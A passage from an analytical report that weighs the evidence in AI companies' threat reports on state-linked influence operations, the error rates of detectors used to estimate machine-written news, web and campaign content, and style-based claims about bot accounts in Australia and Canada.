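Account records are reliable evidence of what a user typed, but the text itself may be false. In an extreme example from the same February report, a person with links to Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to polish status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". These status reports described 300 operators in one province, thousands of fake accounts and over 100 tactics, including impersonating US immigration officials to frighten a dissident.

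A person who writes reports for superiors has an obvious motive to exaggerate, and OpenAI admits that it can't prove or disprove all of these claims, but its investigators checked what they could. In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help with a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and it refused. Some weeks later the user came back with a report on what was clearly the same campaign, including its hashtag. The investigators found that rare hashtag on X, the blogging service Blogspot and the art site Pixiv from late October, next to memes about Takaichi. They also found an X account that had posted a fake obituary of another dissident in the month when, according to Voice of America's Chinese service, such fakes were circulating.

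Those matches make the user's account of the campaigns that left public traces fairly credible. They provide little evidence about the offline intimidation, and even less about the headcount. None of the online material that the investigators found appeared to come from OpenAI's models, so the company learned about an influence operation from its records but could not say which AI, if any, had made most of the content.

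### The China-linked clusters of June 2026

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two more groups of accounts that "likely originated in China". The users wrote in Simplified Chinese and used VPNs to connect, because OpenAI doesn't offer its service in China. One group, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", produced comments and comic strips that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. OpenAI judges that its operators were likely a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The other, "Tech and Tariffs", produced cartoons and comments about American trade policy. Its users' vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they belonged to.

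OpenAI has a stake in the dispute over data centres because it depends on new ones, and it was telling the public that some of the complaints were Chinese propaganda. But its report calls the underlying debate legitimate and says the operators exploited concerns that Americans already had. OpenAI also found almost no engagement with the posts. I see no particular reason to doubt the matches between ChatGPT outputs and posts on X, but a reader who distrusts the company on this subject cannot verify them.

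The report also makes an accusation that doesn't rest on account records. From late 2025, a set of X accounts complained that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data. OpenAI attributes these accounts to the "Tech and Tariffs" network, although none of them appeared to have posted text from its models. It says they repeatedly reposted and interacted with the network's accounts. It also says that accounts from both sets quoted the same stranger's tweet within a few hours, and that the accounts quoting it were all new and had few or no followers. Any outsider could apply these ordinary methods of actor attribution, but X appears to have suspended the accounts that quoted the tweet, so readers mostly have OpenAI's screenshots. OpenAI says the complaints were entirely false, but only it can know that, and it has a strong interest in saying so.

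### The International Burke Institute

The Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 is much easier to examine because most of it was on a public website. The International Burke Institute (IBI) presents itself as an expert community based in Israel and publishes a "sovereignty index" of the world's countries. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), users who "very likely originated in Russia" had ChatGPT write social media posts promoting the institute and told it to hide any sign that the writer was Russian. Some posts appeared on accounts with IBI's name and logo. One of the users also generated posts for a German-language Telegram channel that criticised Ukraine and the German government.

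The website's articles did not come from OpenAI's models. The investigators reviewed 36 of them and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some of it under the wrong name. One article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist. Any reader with a search engine can repeat this exercise, and journalists did something close to it:

- Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, found a listed expert who had no connection with IBI and others who had died before it existed. After OpenAI's post, the site replaced the food scientist's name on the migration article with that of one of its real authors.
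- A vice rector of Masaryk University in Brno told reporters that he had never heard of the institute that listed him, as Šlerka (2026), in *International Burke Institute*, recounts.
- At least three current or former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, were on the list without knowing it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

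This evidence shows that IBI deceived people about its experts, but not that Russians ran it. For the Russian link, outsiders depend on OpenAI and on Meta, which removed related accounts from Facebook and Instagram after reviewing information from OpenAI. Meta has its own data on who ran the Facebook accounts, but it was following OpenAI's lead, so its agreement is only partly independent. A handful of real people in Israel also seem to have represented IBI at conferences and in article submissions, and OpenAI can't say how they relate to the operators in Russia.

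IBI disputes the attribution. In a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post, it "strongly rejects" a report in *Le Monde* based on OpenAI's findings. The institute also argued that third parties may cite its work without cooperating with it. That is true in general and could explain posts by apparently ordinary users, but it explains the branded accounts only if they were not IBI's own. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, has denied being one of IBI's partners, and IBI did not address this in its statement.

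The summary at the top of the Council on Foreign Relations article on the operation contains a small error of AI attribution. According to the summary, the operation used ChatGPT "to build a credible-looking research institute, complete with papers ...". OpenAI reported that people copied most of the papers, and that neither the papers nor the index reports came from its models. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the article, is more careful in the body, where she describes AI as a tool for promoting the institute.

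This kind of slip is easy to make because AI is usually a small part of these operations. None of the first influence operations that OpenAI reported, in 2024, had relied only on AI-generated content (Michigan Public, 2024). In October 2026 the company exposed a Russian front called the Social Research Center. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of the center's published research seemed to be the work of Latin American employees who did not know whom they were working for.

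### What the records miss

A company's records cover only the use of its own models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on private machines, as CopyCop's operators apparently did, and no company will have the prompts. The Chinese user's reports mention experiments with locally run versions of DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese model families. If careful operators switch to such models, careless operators will make up a growing share of the cases in company reports.

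Operators also combine services. A Russian operation known as "Stop News" used ChatGPT to turn Russian texts into video scripts and then write a prompt for each short scene, apparently for another company's video generator. OpenAI could match the scripts to videos on TikTok but couldn't tell which model had made the pictures. In another case, a user asked ChatGPT for image prompts for Google's Gemini and uploaded a picture that seemed to come from Gemini. Only Google could confirm that from its records. Companies can close some of these gaps by sharing information. In 2025, a report by Anthropic allowed OpenAI to link an operation that used Anthropic's models to one OpenAI had banned the year before.

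An exact match also requires the published text to be more or less what the model wrote. In an operation aimed at Africa, a Ghanaian news site ran an article from which someone had removed the em-dashes, which many people regard as a sign of AI, leaving a garbled sentence. OpenAI still recognised the article, but it would presumably have had more trouble if the operators had run the text through another company's model.

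Many outputs never appear in public. OpenAI found likely Chinese users drafting emails that offered paid consulting work to American officials, but could not determine whether anyone had sent them. It cannot see private messages either. An output with no match may be an abandoned draft, a sent email or a post that the platform has already deleted.

OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or part of an attack. It says it relies on patterns of behaviour to tell the difference, but it gives no figure in these reports for bans that it later reversed, so the false positive rate is unknown. OpenAI also chooses which cases to disclose. Its October 2025 discussion of users with apparent links to the Chinese government is based on "a selection of our disruptions", and the company doesn't explain how it selected them.

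### What "over 40 networks" counts

In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had "disrupted and reported" over 40 networks since February 2024. Many of these networks had nothing to do with propaganda, so the total does not measure AI propaganda. Six of the ten case studies in the June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) concern influence operations. The others are a fake-employment scheme, a scam and two pieces on hacking. In the October edition, only two of the seven case studies concern influence operations.

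It is also unclear what counts as one network. Two of the influence operations in the February 2026 report involved a single banned account each, while others involved clusters of accounts. "Stop News" appears in the October 2024 report and again in the October 2025 report, after its operators returned, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it counted the operation as one network or two.

The larger problem is that the total counts only the networks OpenAI has reported, so it depends on how many investigators the company has, what they look for and how often it publishes. If the total doubled next year, that could mean twice as much abuse, better detection or more frequent reporting. The total also can't show how common the abuse is. Estimating that would require knowing what share of all accounts, or of all influence operations, the 40 networks represent, and roughly how many the investigators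 missed.

AI companies can publish rates because they know the total use of their models. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) cites Anthropic's figure that election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of all use of its models in 2024 and just over 1% in the weeks before the US election. This figure covers all election-related use, not just deception, and most of those users were presumably asking ordinary questions. It is also important to check what Microsoft includes in its yearly count of AI use by foreign adversaries.

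### Investigators with less to go on

Meta is in roughly the opposite position to OpenAI. It holds the records of the fake accounts, which are good evidence for actor attribution, but when operators use another company's model, it has to recognise the AI content without that company's records. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) reports that every influence network in it used some generative AI "that we could identify", ranging from a single synthetic profile picture to automated video production. Its captions therefore describe content as "likely AI-generated", whereas OpenAI can check its records of what its own models generated. Meta also publishes technical indicators from its cases in a public repository, which outside researchers can test. The two companies' records complement each other. OpenAI began its investigation of the Africa operation after a tip from Meta, and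 Meta's page settings then showed administrators in Russia and Ukraine.

Graphika, a company that investigates online networks, has neither kind of record. In *Cheap Tricks*, its analysts Sadek and Fulde-Hardy review "Falsos Amigos", a network of 11 websites and 16 social media accounts that passed off articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN as independent news. They conclude that the network "almost certainly" used AI. Their evidence for the article summaries is only stylistic: flowery writing and a liberal use of emojis. They have much stronger evidence for a logo, because an image address in one site's source code contained what looked like the prompt for OpenAI's DALL-E, asking for a "vibrant and sleek logo design". This amounts to a prompt leak, but it proves AI use only for the logo.

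Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* generally finds that AI propaganda is mostly cheaply made and bad, with stiff presenters, broken text and few real viewers. OpenAI's reports broadly agree that audiences are small. But Graphika's sample is biased toward low-quality work, because investigators who depend on public traces find the operations that leave them. A network with fluent text and no watermarks would be harder to notice and harder to identify as AI-made. The report is therefore good evidence that a lot of low-quality AI propaganda exists, but much weaker evidence that there is little of higher quality.

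### Disputes and corrections

Besides IBI's denial, the most interesting disagreement concerns "Sneer Review", an operation that OpenAI described in June 2025 as likely Chinese in origin. Its posts both praised and criticised the closure of the US foreign aid agency, as Connecticut Public (2025) reported. Graphika later observed X accounts using the same tactic for and against China, and also in support of Russia, the Iranian opposition and India's ruling party. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy infer that a commercial firm was probably working for several clients. Both readings could be right, since the firm could be Chinese, but they differ on who wanted the posts. Graphika also describes some of these accounts as only "likely" linked to Sneer Review, so it may partly be describing somebody else.

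OpenAI has published one clear correction. In October 2024 it rated the reach of "Stop News" at Category 3 on the six-level Breakout Scale, largely because the operation seemed to have "information partnerships" with British websites. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and other researchers then showed that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to insert content without the site owners' knowledge. A year later OpenAI lowered the rating to Category 2. Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) also revised the attribution of a persistent Iranian operation, assigning it to a group called "Endless Mayfly".

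None of these cases concerns the central claim, that a particular model wrote a particular text. I found no instance in which anyone showed OpenAI to be wrong about that, but this is weak evidence of accuracy. VIGINUM could correct the "Stop News" rating because the British websites were public, but refuting a match requires OpenAI's own records. A freelance translator whom OpenAI banned by mistake might not know that a threat report had described the account. An outside auditor could check a sample of the matches and bans without making anyone's prompts public, but OpenAI mentions no such audit in these reports.

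## Classifier counts of machine-written news and web pages

AI companies can search the records of their own models, but nobody holds such records for the news or the web as a whole. Researchers have to estimate the total by running a detector on a large sample and counting the texts it flags. In an early example, *Machine-Made Media* (2024), Hanley and Durumeric trained a classifier on news articles of known origin, then ran it on about 15 million articles from mainstream and misinformation websites. Between January 2022 and May 2023, the share it flagged rose by 57% on the mainstream sites and by 474% on the misinformation sites.

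Those increases are relative to a small starting share. A rise of 474% means the final share was 5.74 times the first. If the classifier flagged 1% of the misinformation sites' articles at the start, it flagged 5.7% at the end and still classified about 94% as human-written. The same starting share on the mainstream sites would have grown to 1.6%.

The starting share is also where errors matter most, because ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022. Suppose that half of the early flags were false positives and that the classifier kept making them at the same rate. The true share on the misinformation sites then grew from 0.5% to 5.2%, a rise of about 950%. If all the early flags were wrong, the true share started at zero and its percentage growth is undefined. The gain is 4.7 percentage points in every case, so percentage points are much safer to quote.

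### Flags from before ChatGPT

Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond speculation*, counted AI text in disinformation itself. Their main source was MultiClaim, a collection of social media posts in many languages, each matched to a claim that fact-checkers had examined. They scored every post with two detectors, both built on Google's Gemma 2 model but trained on different texts. They counted a post as machine-generated only if one detector gave a probability of 1.0 that it was and the other gave a probability above 0. The flagged share rose from 0.93% in 2021 to 1.85% in 2023, or from about 230 posts to about 460, with around 25,000 posts a year.

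Language models existed in 2021, but few people used them to write posts, so the whole 0.93% could be false positives. Macko and colleagues partly acknowledge this, writing that flags from earlier years, especially 2019 and before, may be a baseline of false positives or of texts that older software, such as machine translation, produced or altered. Machine translation is a plausible explanation for claims that spread from one country to another. But they don't subtract the baseline from the 2023 figure. They use the lowest precision that their method achieved on five sets of test texts, 93%, to conclude that they can be "highly confident" that AI generated or modified at least 1.7% of the 2023 posts.

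Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on how many of the texts are machine-generated. The 93% comes from a test set that was half machine-generated. There the method caught 69% of the machine-generated texts and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the human ones. If only 2% of the texts were machine-generated, the same error rates would give a precision of about 23%. The 93% therefore doesn't support the step from 1.85% to "at least 1.7%".

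Macko and colleagues also compare the detectors' average scores, which rose between 2021 and 2023 from 0.04 to 0.05 for one detector and from 0.27 to 0.36 for the other. They use these increases to estimate that AI wrote at least 1.5% to 15% of the 2023 posts. The range is too wide to be of much use, and the second detector, which averaged 0.27 on posts from 2021, clearly gives high scores to a lot of human writing.

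The increase is better evidence than either yearly level, because the detectors and the rule stayed the same. A change in the mix of posts could still explain part of the increase. The flagged share was 4.7% for Polish and 4.2% for French but only 0.64% for posts from X, so a higher proportion of Polish posts would have raised the overall share even if AI use had not changed. The comparison between true and false claims is weaker still. The method flagged 1.36% of posts rated "False" and 0.76% of those rated "True", but the second figure is only six of 786 posts.

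### Correcting for a detector's errors

Correcting a flagged total requires two rates. Sensitivity is the share of AI-made items that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of human-made items that it correctly leaves alone, so the false positive rate is 1 minus specificity. The flags come from both groups:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

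Solving this for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. The detector that flagged 278 of 10,000 posts in the earlier example had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. The numerator is 0.0278 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.0178, and the denominator is 0.90 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.89. Dividing them gives 0.02, which matches the true share of 2%.

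The correction works only if the error rates are accurate, and it becomes very unstable when the true share is close to the false positive rate. The table holds sensitivity at 90% and shows how the corrected share changes when the analyst's figure for specificity is slightly wrong.

| Assumed specificity | Corrected share if 2.78% of items carry flags | Corrected share if 45.5% of items carry flags |
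|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 2.5% | 50.3% |
| 99% | 2.0% | 50.0% |
| 98% | 0.9% | 49.4% |
| 97% | −0.3% | 48.9% |

An error of two percentage points in the specificity hardly matters when AI made about half of the items, but it can make the estimate negative when AI made 2% of them. At that low share, the estimate's numerator is a small difference between two similar numbers, the flagged share and the false positive rate. Errors in the sensitivity matter less, since assuming 80% instead of 90% only moves the estimate from 2.0% to 2.3%. Measuring a false positive rate of 1% to within about 0.2 percentage points takes roughly 10,000 texts known to be written by humans, and they have to resemble the texts in the study.

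Macko and colleagues publish their method's error rates on all five test sets, so anyone can apply the correction to the fact-checked posts. The last two columns of this table show the results.

| Test set | False positive rate | Sensitivity | Corrected share, 2021 | Corrected share, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI (texts of many kinds) | 0.25% | 51.9% | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| MULTITuDE (news articles) | 0.93% | 74.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
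| MultiSocial (social media posts) | 1.08% | 49.9% | −0.3% | 1.6% |
| MIX (several older sets combined) | 4.76% | 69.2% | −5.9% | −4.5% |
| SemEval (student essays and news) | 5.79% | 98.5% | −5.2% | −4.2% |

The error rates from MIX and SemEval can't apply to these posts, because they imply a negative share of machine-written posts. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of human texts would have flagged about 5% of the posts even if people had written all of them. As long as a detector is better than chance, its false positive rate on a collection can't be higher than the share it flags, which is 0.93% for the 2021 posts.

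MultiSocial is the closest match because it consists of social media posts. It gives a 2021 share of about zero, as expected if all the flags from that year were mistakes. If the 2021 flag rate is taken as the false positive rate and sensitivity is between 50% and 74%, the true share for 2023 is 1.3% to 1.9%. The published 1.7% falls inside that range, so it may well be about right even though the argument for it is wrong. Sensitivity is the weakest part of this estimate, because detectors are less reliable on short posts and the test sets contain output from particular models, which may not be the ones people used in 2023.

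### Five million web pages

A better way to learn a detector's false positive rate is to run it on older material from the same source. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* includes such a control, with three years of applications to the same master's programme from before ChatGPT. Isley, Gaebler and Goel, who ran the study, found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants more often than others.

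In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) drew 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, dated January 2019 to August 2026. They counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, and estimated that 23.6% of such pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%).

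Thirty of the snapshots date from before 2022, so nearly every flag on their pages is a false positive. Visokay and colleagues tested five detectors and used two for the estimate, Binoculars and an open model from Pangram, the company behind the commercial detector. They set the thresholds so that each detector would wrongly flag 1% of the human texts in a test collection. Both had higher false positive rates on the old web pages, and their weaknesses differed.

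| Pages from before 2022 | Wrongly flagged by the open Pangram model | Wrongly flagged by Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| All English-only pages | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| .com sites | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| .gov sites | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| .edu sites | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 500 to 900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| The best-connected sites | 7.9% | 3.8% |
| Pages in English and another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |

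An analyst who used the open Pangram model without a control would have found more than twice as much "AI text" on .com sites as on .edu sites in years when there was hardly any on either. Binoculars would have shown more on the .edu sites. The open model's false positives also cluster within sites, which suggests that it reacts to page templates as well as to prose. Borrowing error rates from other studies is risky, because Binoculars wrongly flagged 3% of these pages but none of the academic manuscripts that Park, Jeong and Kim tested it on.

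Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4, the company's newer commercial detector, on 20,100 of the old pages to check whether any really were machine-written. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that the open model had flagged. Pangram 4 catches nearly all the AI text that the open model catches, so it should have flagged most of those 1,593 pages if they had been AI-made.

### Languages other than English

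Old pages can't show how much AI text a detector misses, so the researchers measured this on texts they knew were AI-generated. On a collection in eight languages other than English, Binoculars had a sensitivity of 0.151, so it missed about 85% of the AI texts. Visokay and colleagues therefore didn't run it on pages without English, which make up 37% of the total. The open Pangram model, the only detector they used on those pages, had a sensitivity of 0.363. Pangram 4 reached 0.708 on the same texts, so it was possible to detect most of them.

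With a sensitivity that low, the denominator of the correction formula is only about 0.37, so every extra percentage point of flagged pages adds about 2.7 points to the estimate. Any error in the sensitivity is magnified in the same way. The collection also represents the web poorly. Its AI texts came from 2023 models, it has no French, Spanish or Japanese, and more than half of the non-English pages in the sample are in languages it doesn't cover.

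The estimates for August 2026 are 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages without English. Under different model assumptions, the English figure barely changed, while the non-English figure ranged from 13.3% to 18.4%. The English figure was higher every time, so the direction of the gap is fairly reliable, but its size is not.

The same doubt applies to the language comparisons in Macko and colleagues. In a set of Facebook posts about the war in Gaza, they flagged over 10% of the French texts but under 0.5% of the Arabic ones. The Arabic figure is low partly because the counting rule ignored one detector's most confident results in Arabic, since that detector had wrongly flagged more than 10% of human texts in the language. Propagandists may also use AI less in Arabic, but the figure is not a sound basis for deciding where monitoring is unnecessary.

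### How firm the 24% is

For English pages, Visokay and colleagues had two verdicts on each page and extended the correction to use both. They grouped pages by language, length, type of site and how well other sites link to them. They used a statistical model to estimate the detectors' error rates jointly with the AI share in each group and snapshot. Because the sample deliberately overrepresented well-linked sites, they weighted each group by its number of pages in the whole archive.

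The estimate for recent years depends on an assumption that can't be fully checked against the data. Nobody knows which pages published after 2021 were written by people, so a rise in flags could mean more AI text or that the detector has begun to misclassify more human text. The researchers assumed that the error rates changed once, after the control period, and then stayed the same. Fifteen versions of the model that share this assumption and let the AI share change over time put the August 2026 figure between 22.3% and 24.2%. A version with no change in the error rates gave 27.7% but fitted the data much worse. When the researchers let the false positive rate drift gradually instead, in a small pilot, the figure fell to between 9% and 22%. They could not tell from the pilot data which assumption was better.

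The published interval of 22.9% to 24.4% therefore greatly understates the uncertainty. It would be more accurate to say "roughly a quarter, if the detectors' errors have been stable." The overall increase is not in serious doubt, since even the lowest pilot figure is far above the estimates from before 2022.

Using two detectors also helped less than it might seem. On test texts, Binoculars caught between 34% and 73% of the AI-generated or co-written material, but on recent web pages it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that the open Pangram model flagged. In the statistical model, this gap is due to Binoculars having very low sensitivity on real web pages, at or near the level of chance for some groups. Alternatively, many of the open model's recent flags could be wrong, but that would require human web writing to have changed since 2021 in ways that confuse the detector. Either way,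 the 24% figure depends mostly on one detector. Pangram 4 had a false positive rate close to zero on the old pages, so running it on a few thousand pages from 2026 would be a useful check.

Other counts of the web differ mainly because they measure something else. Visokay and colleagues cite the Pew Research Center's figure of 10% for English pages, and the marketing firm Graphite's finding that nearly half of newly published English-language articles were written mainly by AI. A snapshot of the web also includes pages that people wrote years ago. Pew reported the raw share of flagged pages. Visokay and colleagues calculate that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of English pages if they included pages with little text. They say that this range brackets Pew's 10%, but the whole range is above 10%, so some of the disagreement remains unexplained.

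None of these figures measures disinformation. The 24% includes the websites of small businesses, such as dog walkers and roofers, whose owners used a chatbot to edit their text, and it leaves out most social media. But it does give investigators a baseline. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 27.5% of pages on the least-connected sites contain AI text, compared with 11.6% on the best-connected ones. AI-written articles on an obscure website are therefore ordinary in 2026, and alone they are very weak evidence that the site belongs to an influence operation.

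### Campaign material in the United States

Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, collected websites, emails and X posts from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates for American offices between 2023 and 2025. Pangram flagged 7.6% of nearly 30,000 texts as AI-generated or mixed, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini flagged 6.1% of about 104,600 images. These shares are not corrected for classifier errors, and the data begin in 2023, so there is no control sample from before ChatGPT.

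The missing control probably matters little for the text. Even with a false positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 90%, correcting for these errors would only lower 7.6% to 7.4%. The 8.2% figure for X posts is less certain because the posts are short. Like the newspaper figure, the 7.6% is weakened by including texts labelled mixed.

Campaign spending reports are a rough outside check on the detectors. Among the candidates with available content, 129 had reported paying for AI tools, and the detectors found no AI content from about half of them. This is little evidence of how much AI text the detectors missed, because the tools that candidates reported most often were mainly for outreach or logistics. Spending records and detectors pick up different kinds of AI use.

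The image count is much less reliable. Gueorguieva and colleagues justify using a chatbot as an image detector by citing an earlier study of X during the 2024 election, for which they report a false positive rate of 6.5% and a false negative rate of 1.6%. The first version of that study, *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025), used GPT-4o to classify about 2.5 million images. GPT-4o labeled 12.3% of the images that got a usable answer as AI-generated.

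If the 6.5% is a share of the images that GPT-4o flagged, about one flag in fifteen was wrong. If it is a share of the authentic images, which is what "false positive rate" normally means, GPT-4o made far more mistakes, because there are many more authentic images than flagged ones.

| What the 6.5% and 1.6% are shares of | Flags that were wrong | Estimated true share of AI images |
|---|---|---|
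| Flagged and unflagged images | 6.5% | About 13% |
| Authentic and AI-generated images | About half | About 6% |

Gueorguieva and colleagues say the check covered "2,000 AI labeled images". This more likely means images that an AI had labelled as either AI-generated or authentic than images that GPT-4o had called AI-generated, because a sample with no images it had passed as authentic can't produce a false negative rate. Both rows of the table are still possible under this reading, and the estimated share of AI images in the election discussion differs by a factor of two depending on which is correct.

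In the test in the first version of the study, GPT-4o achieved an F1-score, a measure that combines precision and sensitivity, of 0.96 on a balanced set of 2,400 images, which is compatible with any false positive rate from zero to about 8%. The set was also easier to classify than real election posts. Its authentic images were randomly selected from a general collection of web pictures, and its AI images included examples from Midjourney's own website and a forum for DALL-E pictures. Edited photographs and political memes would presumably be harder to classify.

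The campaign study's own check is more informative, though its error rates are easy to misread. GPT-5.4-mini classified 340 images from the earlier study, half labelled AI-generated and half authentic. Its answers matched the labels 78.3% of the time, with 16.5% false negatives and 5.2% false positives. These figures add up to 100%, so they must be shares of all 340 images. The false positives are therefore about 18 of the 170 images labelled authentic, which is a conventional false positive rate of about 10%. By the same arithmetic, the model missed about a third of the images labelled AI-generated.

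GPT-5.4-mini flagged 6.1% of the campaign images, so correcting for a 10% false positive rate gives a negative share of AI-made images. Either the test images must have been harder to judge than the campaign images, or some of the labels were wrong. If the labels were GPT-4o's verdicts, the 78.3% only measures how often two OpenAI models agree. In either case, the check can't show how many of the flagged campaign images were made by AI.

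The uncertainty also affects one of the study's main conclusions, that campaigns rarely disclose their use of AI. The researchers found no disclosure on any of 505 X posts with flagged images. That is strong evidence of non-disclosure if nearly all the images were AI-made, but an unknown number may be authentic photographs, which need no disclosure. Incumbents' campaigns scored about 20% lower for AI use than challengers' did, and this gap could be real or could arise because the image model tends to flag the cheaper graphics of less experienced campaigns. Testing the model on pictures from the 2018 and 2020 campaigns would help to settle both questions, because nearly every flag on them would be a mistake.

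## Short posts judged by their style: the Linda Reynolds accounts in Australia

Researchers who measure how much text is AI-generated run software on thousands of items, but most claims that AI wrote a particular social media post come from people who have only read it and found it odd. One such claim in Australia spread from X to the national news and a courtroom in less than two days, and along the way it grew to include an allegation that a foreign government was involved.

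In August 2024 Linda Reynolds, a senator and former defence minister, was suing her former staffer Brittany Higgins for defamation over social media posts about how Reynolds had handled Higgins's allegation that a colleague had raped her. On 19 August at least 37 X accounts posted very similar messages supporting Reynolds within a few hours of each other. They condemned the "heartless" attacks on her and called for politics to be a safe place for women. The accounts had generic names, nonsensical biographies and women's photographs, and many claimed to be in the United States.

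### From X to the Supreme Court

Hardly anyone saw the original posts. Thomas (2024) reports in *Generative AI Will Increase Misinformation About Disinformation* that screenshots of them reached hundreds of thousands of people, because real users shared them, suggesting that Reynolds had paid for the bots. A small left-wing outlet offered $5,000 for proof of who was paying. On 20 August the mainstream media picked up the story. Many headlines and expert comments mentioned a "foreign actor", and some said a foreign state was probably responsible. Reynolds's spokesperson had to deny that she knew anything about the accounts.

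The claim reached the Supreme Court of Western Australia the same day. Clarke's *Reynolds vs Higgins day 13* reports that Reynolds's lawyer, Martin Bennett, told the judge that, according to that morning's media, the accounts were "potentially foreign state actors". Thomas writes that Bennett gave the court incorrect information. That is a little harsh, since Bennett was passing on a news report and said "potentially", but there was no evidence behind the report.

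Justice Paul Tottle relied on the similar wording, the coincidence in timing and the scattered locations. All three cues support his conclusion that the posts were unlikely to be genuine comments by individuals. He also said that the activity merited the description of an attack, which implies that somebody had chosen the target, but none of the three cues is evidence of that.

It isn't even clear which posts he meant. Lawyers had also drawn the court's attention to posts about Fiona Brown, a witness whom the judge had excused from testifying. One of these posts suggested that he would be held accountable for excusing her. A program that comments on the news would have posted about Brown as soon as she made headlines, but an angry person could also have written some of the posts.

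### What else the accounts posted

Thomas, who investigates influence operations for the Centre for Information Resilience, read the accounts' other posts. One account posed as a Los Angeles woman interested in city affairs and then as a Canadian opposed to Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader. The network posted for and against both sides of politics in the United States, Canada and Australia, usually in favour of moderation and civility. The topics followed the headlines, so Thomas infers that the operators fed news stories to an AI model and posted its comments.

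This range of subjects is strong evidence against the theory that Reynolds paid for the posts. Thomas points out that the same reasoning would implicate Justin Trudeau, Kamala Harris and the management of Los Angeles's animal services. Many of the accounts followed cryptocurrency promoters, marketers and influencers, and Thomas thinks the operators may have been preparing accounts to sell as fake followers, using the AI posts to make them look active. This commercial explanation is less certain, and nobody has identified a seller or a buyer.

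Thomas found no consistent message in the Australian case, which makes it less likely that the varied subjects were camouflage. DC Weekly surrounded its invented stories with thousands of ordinary ones, but the invented stories repeatedly promoted the same message. A political purpose is usually evident from an account's posts. Linvill and Warren (2024), in *Digital Yard Signs*, describe a network of at least 686 AI-driven X accounts that posed as conservatives, took sides in Republican primaries and attacked Democrats in general elections.

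The Reynolds accounts fitted neither of the two patterns that Thomas says make state involvement plausible. In the first, accounts spread a state's own propaganda in a coordinated way, as the Chinese network Spamouflage does. In the second, a campaign is large, long and expensive, with a clear political agenda and no way of making money, like the Russian operation Doppelganger. Even when a campaign fits one of these patterns, Thomas adds, credible attributions usually come from platforms or law enforcement, which can see data that outsiders can't.

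The AI attribution is plausible, but it also rests mostly on style. Thomas reports no leaked prompt, detector score or company record. The best argument for it is that the accounts posted fluent comments on the news of three countries, which would be a lot of work to write by hand for so little benefit.

### Cues in the text and cues in the behaviour

A similar incident in Canada two weeks earlier produced much better data. On 3 August 2024, hundreds of X accounts claimed to have just attended a Pierre Poilievre rally in Kirkland Lake, a town in northern Ontario, and to be "buzzing" with its energy. The left-wing New Democratic Party's *Did the Conservatives hire bot farms for Pierre Poilievre's northern Ontario tour* (2024) said that the posts had identical wording and asked whether the Conservatives had hired offshore bot farms. Researchers at Toronto Metropolitan University at first also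 thought the text was "copypasta", a passage that people paste over and over. Social Media Lab's *Welcome To The Battle Of The Bots* attributed it to an amateur with limited resources.

Of the 141 posts still online two weeks later, 140 had different texts, according to the Canadian Digital Media Research Network's debrief, *August 3 bot activity on X related to rally in Kirkland Lake* (2024). Copying, which needs no AI, would have produced identical posts, so 140 versions of the same anecdote suggest a program that rewrites text. Some posts stopped in the middle of a word at 280 characters, X's standard limit, which a person typing them would have noticed. Five of them mentioned meeting a single mother in Kirkland Lake.

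The table sorts the cues from the two cases and gives an innocent explanation for each.

| Cue | What it concerns | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stock phrases such as "buzzing" or "heartless attacks" | Text | People repeat slogans and fashionable words |
| An even, polite, slightly lifeless tone | Text | The writer works in public relations or in a second language |
| Many emojis or hashtags | Text | Plenty of people like them |
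| A post that breaks off at the character limit | Text | Someone pasted in a longer text carelessly |
| Many versions of one message on different accounts | Text and behaviour | A campaign asked its supporters to use their own words |
| Posts within the same few hours | Behaviour | People react to the same news |
| New accounts with few followers and odd biographies | Behaviour | Newcomers, and people who want to stay anonymous |
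| One account with several life stories | Behaviour | Hardly any, unless the account changed hands |

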